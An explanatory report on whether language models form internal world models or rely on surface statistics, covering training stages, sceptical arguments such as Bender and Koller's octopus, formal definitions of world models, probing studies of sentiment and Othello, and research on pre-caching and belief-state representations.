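# Do language models learn general internal intuitions or only surface statistics?

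## How language models are trained and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. Developers train it on trillions of words and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models can translate, write working programs and solve mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about what inside them makes this possible. Some think that training gives a model internal representations of the things text is about, and that these carry over to new problems. Others think it learns only *surface statistics*, meaning patterns in which words occur near each other, which a model can exploit without representing what the text is about. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some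 model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### From text to a base model

Models work on *tokens*, units that are usually a word or part of a word. A program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. During *pretraining* the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it did:

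$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Jason Wei's *Six intuitions about large language models* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The capital of Denmark is". If "Copenhagen" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.60, the loss at that position is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is about 3.0, and it would be 11.5 if the model gave 100,000 tokens equal probability. The training program then calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This raises the score for "Copenhagen" and lowers the scores for the other tokens, especially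 those the model had given a high probability.

The network that does this is nearly always a *transformer*. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. This vector starts the *residual stream*, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "Denmark" and "capital". The second, a small feed-forward network, processes each position's vector separately and adds its result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Much of the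 dispute is about whether some of these activations represent things like countries and capitals, or only which words tend to follow which.

Few developers publish the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the models can handle. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions. The team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the middle phase, so even a base model's training data can include more than raw web text.

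### From a base model to an assistant

*Helpfulness tuning* turns the base model into an assistant in two stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that developers first train the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, using the same next-token loss as for the base model. One such collection for the earlier OLMo 2 models holds 866,138 prompts. Developers then take two answers to one prompt, mark the better one, and use these preferences to train the model further. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the older method in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. People's judgements train a reward function, which then scores answers the model produces. A newer method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model directly on the pairs, without a reward function.

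Current leading systems also undergo reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Instead of a learned reward function, a rule-based checker determines whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the work into a generator, which writes attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model on them. Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that an attempt may run to thousands of steps before it is graded, and that the final score is then used as the training signal for every step.

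Base training for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 of the 56 days, and everything afterwards took about 9. The proportions may be very different at the big laboratories. Sutskever relayed claims he had seen on Twitter that some of them now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. For several open models, including the OLMo family, the developers released a copy after each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to follow the changes from stage to stage.

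None of these training signals specifies how the network should arrive at its output. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. The comparison is a fair reply to the argument that a network trained to predict tokens must contain only token statistics, but it doesn't show that the network has general understanding. *LLMs and World Models* describes a network trained to spot malignant skin lesions that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. The designers wanted the network to learn a concept of a lesion, but the training rewarded this shortcut just as well.

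### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known sceptical argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines *meaning* as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, which concern something outside language.

1. To learn a language's meaning is to learn this relation between expressions and things that are not language.
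2. A language model's only training task is to predict strings, so form is all it ever receives.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal to reconstruct the relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

The contentious claim is that form carries too little signal, and a thought experiment supports it. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, O doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, so it replies with the sort of thing B used to say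 ("Cool idea, great job!"). A may be satisfied because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, when a bear chases A and she begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, O cannot help her.

Bender and Koller also make this argument with a plainer example. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They argue that the training data would not contain the information the model needs to do this.

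Bender and Koller argue that more text would not be enough, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument. It assumes that a system without their kind of meaning can only store pairs, when it might instead have learned a compact rule for how ropes, nails and levers behave in descriptions, without ever having encountered a rope. They grant that quite abstract structure, such as graphs of who did what to whom in a sentence, could perhaps be learned from form alone. So the argument bears on whether a model's words refer to anything, but leaves open how much structure lies behind them.

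Bender and Koller's forecast about performance has held up less well. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the plea for help with a bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day assistants answer such a plea with usable advice. A defender can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, and that an assistant learns from more than form. The second reply has some force, because Bender and Koller accept that the unit tests in public code, which pair inputs with outputs, could give a suitably equipped learner partial grounding. Reinforcement learning with a checker that runs the code deliberately supplies much the same thing. The premise that a model receives only form fits a base model much better than a finished assistant.

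A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that a model's text rests on no communicative intent, no model of the reader's mind and no model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers supply the coherence because people imagine a speaker behind any fluent text. They called the model a *stochastic* (random) parrot because it is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine.

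Bender and Koller also cite a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, a Google language model of the time. BERT seemed good at judging whether one sentence implies another, but it relied largely on word overlap, and its accuracy fell significantly below chance on sentences designed to make that shortcut fail. The result shows that a model can do well on a respected test by using a shortcut instead of reasoning, but not whether much larger models use the same shortcut. The claim of "no model of the world" in the 2021 paper is about a network's internals, but the paper infers it from the training data without examining any activations.

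### The argument from prediction

Sutskever drew the opposite conclusion from the same training task. He told Patel in the 2023 interview that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He argued that a network can compress the statistics of text only by capturing whatever in the world produced them. He also reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas cause what they write, so good enough prediction should recover something of those too.

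Wei gives concrete examples of what predicting the next word of web text can involve, including grammar, translation, and arithmetic such as completing "3 + 8 + 4 =". A model could have memorized that answer, but there are a billion ways to add three numbers from 0 to 999, and no text contains them all. A procedure for addition also takes far less space to store than a billion answers, so a network with limited capacity that must do well on sums it has never seen would do better to store the procedure.

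*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) argues that optimising prediction error well enough should lead to robust world models, so the open question is whether current models have them. It concedes that standard models often look fragile, make things up and contradict themselves. Wei notes that the overall loss is an average over a huge number of tasks, which improve at different times. Suppose a rule of thumb and the true procedure disagree on one token in a million, and the rule of thumb adds 3 units of loss there. Correcting it lowers the average by only 0.000003, which is a very weak training signal, even though that token may be exactly the case a user cares about.

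### Why good answers do not settle it

A program can play tic-tac-toe without ever losing by looking up each move in a list. The list has 4,520 unrelated entries, one for every position in which there is still a move to make, and each entry gives the best move. A second program can play equally well by applying the rules and searching ahead for completed lines. If the second program was used to fill in the list, the two will make the same move in every position. An observer could not tell them apart by watching them play, however many games they played, even though only the second contains a procedure for detecting a threatened line.

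One way to find out is to change the game. The list is useless on a four-by-four board, while the searching program needs only the new board size. The other way is to inspect how the programs work internally.

Ned Block's imaginary machine "Blockhead" holds conversations by looking up stored replies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this kind of mimicry as its null hypothesis, and concludes that rejecting it still depends on close study of how models learn and what happens inside them. No real model can be a complete Blockhead, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different sequences of twenty tokens, while the larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. A model could still be a mixture of stored fragments, rules of thumb and general procedures, and nobody can determine the proportions from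 its answers.

### Four claims

In this report, an *internal intuition* is a learned representation or computation that a model applies without spelling it out and that works on problems unlike its training text. Reasoning that a model writes out step by step is separate, though it may draw on such intuitions. Saying that a model has an internal intuition involves four claims, which people on both sides tend to treat as one.

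The weakest claim is that the model *represents* something, meaning that its activations carry information about it. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports a study in which models developed an internal distinction between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events.

The claim that a model contains some information is separate from the claim that it *uses* that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, and someone mopping up milk with it uses neither kind. Yetman reserves the word "representation" for information that plays a part in what the system does. Here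 it is more convenient to keep the two claims apart, since they call for different experiments.

A model may use an internal representation that is not *coherent*, meaning that its parts do not fit together into one consistent picture. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York City without forming an accurate map of the city.

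The last claim is that the representation *transfers* to conditions unlike those in training. *LLMs and World Models* describes a network that had apparently mastered the video game Breakout, but whose play collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Sutskever himself also has doubts about transfer. In the 2025 interview he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem. This is compatible with what he said in 2023 if he was talking then about what a model represents, rather than how well that representation transfers.

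## What would count as an internal model of the world

People who argue about whether language models have a "world model" often use the phrase to mean different things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that researchers can test by experiment. One of its examples is a small network from 2017 that learned to track whether a review was favourable without being trained to do so.

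### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers, called units or neurons. Training took about a month and consisted of one pass through 82 million reviews.

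The team then fed the units' values into a simple classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. A single cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of a standard set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they fixed the unit at 1 while the network generated reviews, it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and when they fixed it at −1, it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products.

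### The definition

To define a world model, Li and colleagues divide a network into two parts. The first turns the input into activations, and the second turns those activations into the output. In a transformer, the division can fall after any layer, and the activations are then the residual stream at every token position. The definition also includes the world that produced the input and a simplified version of that world.

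| Symbol | What it stands for | In the 2017 network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world that produced the data | reviewers and their opinions |
| $\alpha$ | the process that turns the world into data | writing and collecting reviews |
| $X$ | the input | the text of a review |
| $f_1$ | the first part of the network | the computation from text to units |
| $Z$ | the activations at the cut | the values of the units |
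| $f_2$ | the rest of the network | the computation from units to prediction |
| $Y$ | the output | a prediction of the next character |
| $M$ | a simplified version of the world | the reviewer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1$ | a function from $W$ to $M$ | a person's judgement of the sentiment |
| $g$ | a function from $Z$ to $M$ | reading the value of one unit |

The activations contain a world model if

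$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The equation requires two routes from the world to $M$ to give the same answer. On the first route, a person judges how the reviewer felt. On the second, the reviewer writes the review, the network processes it, and a researcher reads the sentiment neuron. With real networks the two answers rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and how good it has to be depends on the case.

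Without a limit on $g$, the definition would be trivial to satisfy. Suppose a "network" just copied the review into $Z$. A sufficiently powerful $g$ could work out the sentiment from the copy by itself, and the copy would then count as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, gives the same reason for keeping probes simple, since a deep network used as a probe might learn to interpret the text on its own. Li and colleagues therefore require researchers to choose $g$ from a limited class fixed in advance, such as linear functions or the value of a single neuron. They also restrict $\varphi_1$, because otherwise a researcher could pick any pattern in the activations and define $M$ as whatever that pattern responds to. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, they accept functions that a person can understand and label, and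 admit that this criterion is vague.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read $M$ straight from the input. This excludes networks that only pass on what the data already displays. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained on successive measurements of one quantity in a system of $n$ changing quantities. The network's activations may mirror the whole system, but a theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive measurements placed side by side already do so. For a system of three quantities, seven measurements are enough. The maps of cities that researchers have found in language models may likewise not be learned in this sense, because counts of which words occur together already contain some geography.

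Whether the sentiment neuron counts as learned depends on the comparison. No single character of a review reveals its sentiment, so the neuron easily counts as learned when compared with readouts that look at one number in the input. However, an earlier classifier built on words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same IMDB reviews, 0.43 points below the neuron. On a much larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier over 500,000 common word sequences slightly beat all the network's units together, by 95.64% to 95.22%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the phrase classifiers fit many weights and the neuron needs only one cut-off. In such cases, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether an equally simple readout still works. Radford and colleagues report no such check. Their figures show at most that the network condensed sentiment, which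 was already fairly easy to get from the words, into one number.

A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could recover $M$ from the output $Y$. This excludes a representation of sentiment in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, because the network must contain that information just before it answers. The neuron passes, since you can't tell whether the reviewer was happy from a prediction that the next character is probably "t". (Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) When a user asks an assistant whether a review is positive, a representation of sentiment doesn't meet the condition, because the assistant's answer states the sentiment.

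Even a learned and emergent model might do nothing. Suppose the activations have two halves, and the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe could find a perfect world model in the first half that never affects a single prediction. A *causal* world model is one that the output depends on. In the strongest version, which Li and colleagues call causally complete, $M$ alone determines the output:

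$$f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

Here $\varphi_2$ is some function from $M$ to the output. They think this is realistic only for small networks on artificial tasks. The weaker version picks out one aspect $A$ of the output, using a function $h$ from $Y$ to $A$, and requires $M$ to predict that aspect:

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

In this version $\varphi_2$ goes from $M$ to $A$, and $A$ must vary, or the test would be too easy. For the 2017 network, $A$ is the sentiment of the text it writes. The neuron isn't causally complete, because the next character also depends on spelling, grammar and the product being reviewed. It does seem to be causal in the weaker sense, but the 2017 paper doesn't show how strong the effect was. The paper prints random samples for each setting, including a supposedly negative one that begins "Great little item," but doesn't count how many came out as intended.

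Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the sentiment neuron was. They removed it from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose very slightly on a set of short film reviews. On the short reviews, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues had suggested that this neuron held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment, which was evidently wrong. But Donnelly and Roegiest didn't remove the neuron from the network while it was generating text, so their result doesn't test the causal claim. It doesn't refute the world model either, because the definition requires only one simple readout that works and allows there to be others.

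Another of their tests fits less well with the idea that $M$ is the reviewer's opinion. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, and the accuracy of the classifier using all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A reader would still recognize a scathing review as negative with one stray word at the end. The test didn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as estimating *local* sentiment. It may have tracked the sentiment of the last few words, which would be a much less interesting $M$ than the reviewer's opinion.

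Finally, a *local* world model works only in some part of $W$. Including this condition avoids the assumption that a model found in one setting operates everywhere. The 2017 network was trained only on product reviews, and it did poorly at judging the similarity in meaning between image descriptions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish." That result concerns the whole network, not the neuron, but it shows how narrow the training was. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than local models in a general-purpose system.

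The basic equation tests whether a network represents something, and the learned and emergent conditions keep that claim from being trivial. The causal condition tests whether the network uses the representation. Transfer depends on how much of $W$ the model covers and whether that part extends beyond the training data. Of the four claims, the definition handles coherence least well. If the equation held exactly, the readout would always match a real state of the world, so it would be coherent. An approximate match doesn't guarantee this. Suppose $M$ is a board of 64 squares and the readout gets each square right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole board is right only about 27% of the time, and some of the wrong boards may be positions that no game could reach.

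### Maps and orreries

The definition covers only the current state of the world. It doesn't require a network to be able to work out what would happen if something changed, which many people consider necessary for a world model.

Andreas treats having a world model as a matter of degree and ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A printed map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up, but not what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the orbits are built into its gears. A full physical simulation can show that too, but it needs far more computation and is much harder to set up. Andreas places language models in ordinary use somewhere between maps and orreries, and thinks they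 may move further up when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Li and colleagues say that their definition corresponds to a map.

Andreas's ranking is mostly about coherence and transfer. A map would be incoherent if it drew Mercury so large that it would hit Venus. To answer questions about swapped planets, a model has to transfer what it contains to conditions nobody has observed. As an example of where language models fall short, he notes that researchers can edit a model's activations so that it names Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but related facts don't change to match. He compares this to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to adjust.

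A map is also useless without a reader, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* asks what reads the map inside a network. In Li and colleagues' definition, the reader can only be $f_2$, the rest of the network, so the causal condition tests whether $f_2$ uses the map.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what a network connects.

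*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. One example is a feature (a direction in the activations) that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is evidence that the model represents the bridge and uses the representation, but it reveals little about whether the facts the model holds about the bridge fit together.

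*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts. Some of these facts are fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and others change as the model processes more text, such as the position in a board game. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence is a network trained on Othello moves. Coherence starts to matter at this level, because the states of the individual squares have to form a single board position.

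*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. One example is a tiny transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training data. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also got nearly all the unseen sums right, and researchers who examined its internal workings found that it was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. This is good evidence of transfer to new sums. But all the sums used the same modulus, and the network had one layer and learned nothing else, so it shows that next-token training can produce such a rule, but not that it usually does so in a large model.

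### Whether tracking states is enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even a world model that includes the rules by which things change would fall short of human understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips over the first. One domino, which would fall if the machine found a divisor, stays standing. An observer who tracked every domino could predict this and explain that none of its neighbours knocked it over. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which a record of the dominoes' positions would not include.

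In another of their cases, a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. In another, a student can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

One could reply that a world model might include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if the states can include anything, no failure could ever count against the theory. This objection seems too strong against the definition by Li and colleagues. A researcher could say in advance that $M$ is whether the number is prime, look for a simple readout of it, change it, and see whether the network now predicts a different pattern of falling dominoes. That experiment could easily fail. The objection is stronger when the question is whether a network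 grasps why Bohr needed the jumps, because it is much harder to think of a similar test for that.

A network could satisfy all four claims about the dominoes and still fail to grasp the point about primes, so Gupta and Pruthi's standard for understanding doesn't test any of the four. An internal intuition can therefore be real and useful without being understanding in their sense. They don't claim that AI models can't understand.

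### Why the answer may be a mixture

Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss, so a language model can have both a world model and a set of heuristics (rules that give the right answer on some inputs without following the general procedure). Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models run many mechanisms in parallel, including memorised passages, counts of word sequences and general rules. They suggest asking which mechanism handles a particular task, since the model has no single level of understanding.

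Li and colleagues' definition leads to a similar view. If the equations hold only approximately, the world model explains only part of what the network does, and heuristics may explain the rest. The Othello network seems to be an example, since it relies less on its internal board near the end of a game. Andreas also expects a mix of world models and heuristics. In one of his experiments, models processed instructions for pouring liquids between beakers. A rule that checked only whether the word "empty" had been applied to a beaker could often predict whether it was empty. Simple rules like this were almost as accurate as his probe.

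A network that uses a world model for some inputs and shortcuts for others would be easy to mistake for one that always uses the world model. Suppose a network that predicts moves in a board game uses its internal representation of the board in 70% of positions and a shortcut in the rest. The representation might still be present in its activations in every position, so a probe would read it correctly each time. To find the 30% in which the network doesn't use it, a researcher would have to change the representation in many different positions and record where the predicted move changes as a result.

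## How next-token training can produce features beyond the next token

During pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each next token. This explains why a model would learn to put "Copenhagen" after "The capital of Denmark is", but not obviously why it would track things that don't affect the next token, such as the colour of an Othello piece when that colour doesn't change which moves are legal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace such features to the training signal. They call a feature useless at a given position if a perfect next-token predictor wouldn't need it there.

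### Three paths for the training signal

The gradient measures how the loss would change with each parameter. Rofin and colleagues pick one point in the network, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $k$, and split the gradient into parts according to the path each part takes relative to that point.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen" and the chosen position is "Denmark". The next token is "is", as it would be for any other country. *Direct learning* is the part of the training signal that comes from this one prediction, and it reinforces only features that help predict "is".

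One position after "Denmark", the model has to predict "Copenhagen", and its attention can read whatever it computed at "Denmark". The training signal from an error in that prediction passes back through attention and trains the model to look up the capital at "Denmark", before it is needed, which is called *pre-caching*.

*Circuit sharing* arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In a table of countries and capitals, "Copenhagen" may come directly after "Denmark", so the model learns to look up the capital there because it helps predict the next token. The model uses the same parameters when "Denmark" appears in an ordinary sentence, and they may produce the capital there too.

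To separate the paths, Rofin and colleagues compute each loss twice. $L_j$ is the ordinary loss on the prediction made at position $j$. $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ has the same value, but the calculation of its gradient treats the activations at the chosen point as constants, so no training signal passes through them ("sg" stands for stop-gradient). The full gradient is then

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

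Each subtraction leaves only the signal that went through the chosen point. The pre-caching sum covers later positions because earlier ones receive no information from position $i$. The last term collects every path that avoids the point. The stop-gradient terms cancel when the three parts are added, so the equation always holds. For the same reason, it doesn't predict how large each part will be, which has to be measured in experiments.

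### Training without pre-caching

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They contrasted it with a simpler explanation, *breadcrumbs*, in which a model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and some of it happens to be useful later. To tell the two apart, they used *myopic training*, in which later positions can still read earlier activations but send no training signal back to them.

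The first experiment used a task in which it helps to calculate ahead. Whenever a random switch was on, the model had to output the sum of the sines of ten scaled earlier inputs. Otherwise, it only had to repeat the current input. Calculating each sine as its input arrived did not help with the current output but made the later sum easy. Even with the switch on only 1% of the time, ordinary training produced a model that calculated the sines in advance, although any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed ($0.99^{10}$). The model's normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

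The difference was much smaller on real text. A model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a much higher loss, 5.33, so breadcrumbs seem to account for most of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But that experiment started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so part of the growing gap could come from the difficulty of unlearning pre-caching.

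Rofin and colleagues also removed circuit sharing, by using one set of parameters for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. In one of their toy tasks, each sequence has ten random tokens, then ten tokens drawn from the most frequent of those. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one. Models trained without pre-caching or circuit sharing represented this feature least reliably during that part, and restoring either mechanism made the representation more reliable.

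In a harder version of the task, the model had to predict which tokens had most often followed the token "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each token that comes after an "A" in the first layer and counting the marked tokens in the second. The marks are useless until the counting starts. On average, models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time with pre-caching and about 76% of the time without it. So pre-caching can determine whether a model learns a multi-step computation at all.

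### Where the Othello board comes from

Removing a path shows whether training needs it, but not how much it contributed to a particular feature in an ordinary run. To measure this, Rofin and colleagues trained each model twice, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. After the first run, they fitted linear probes to find the direction $w$ that encodes a feature in the residual stream $r$. During the second run, they tracked the mismatch between the current parameters $\theta$ and the final ones $\theta^*$:

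$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

They then calculated how much each part of the gradient reduced $R$, summed over all of training. A positive total means that part helped build the feature.

They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on random Othello games. A square counted as useful if flipping its piece would change which moves are legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each path.

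| Path | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning has no detectable influence, and most of the signal seems to come from circuit sharing. This makes sense because a piece that is irrelevant now would matter in many other positions, and the network uses the same parameters for all of them. The probes were less accurate on these squares than on the useful ones, which may help explain why other researchers found the network's representation of the board fragile. The figures come from a single model and cover only the 16 central squares. They may also understate pre-caching, since a myopic Othello model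 represented the board much worse, though it also played worse.

### Stories and look-ahead

The same team trained four-layer models on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 8% to under 4%. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. Simple syntax evidently doesn't need pre-caching, presumably because it helps predict the next word. One feature in the middle layers did depend on pre-caching: how far through the original story a token came. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer this from the content.

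The gap of 0.76 is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in a much larger model, especially if pre-caching grows with size. The two teams used different texts and amounts of training, and neither result is enough to determine how much pre-caching a present-day model does.

Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters in this version, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. They switched off one feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

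$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in predictions of later tokens}}{\text{change in prediction of the next token}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests a pre-cached feature, and a low $Q$ suggests a direct one. Among the 14,565 features analysed, those for code and formal structure were more likely to have a very high or very low $Q$. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had a $Q$ of about 13,700, while one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had a $Q$ of 0.002.

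Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations at a single position. If look-ahead came mainly from pre-caching, these maps should have relied most on high-$Q$ features. They relied more on direct features, which the team considers strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a feature can score low on this test and still be important. For example, a feature for class definitions might affect much of the code that follows without indicating which token comes exactly three places later. $Q$ also describes the finished model, not its training, and an average over thousands of features can't rule out planning in particular tasks, such as writing rhymes.

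### What a perfect predictor has to track

The gradient argument explains how a model could acquire features that aren't needed to predict the next token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead ask what perfect prediction would require. Their answer is a precise version of Sutskever's argument that predicting text well means understanding whatever produced it.

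They assume that the data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 chosen by a fair coin. It has three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, one for each part of the pattern that can come next.

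A reader who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know the state and can only assign a probability to each one. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, $\eta$. After seeing a token $x$, an ideal reader updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, if in state $a$, emits $x$ and moves to state $b$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With the states in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$, the matrices are

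$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The reader starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 1, the process was either in $S_1$, which always emits 1, or in $S_R$, which emits 1 half the time. The products are (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing them by their sum, 1/2, gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, the products are (1/3, 1/3, 0) and the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

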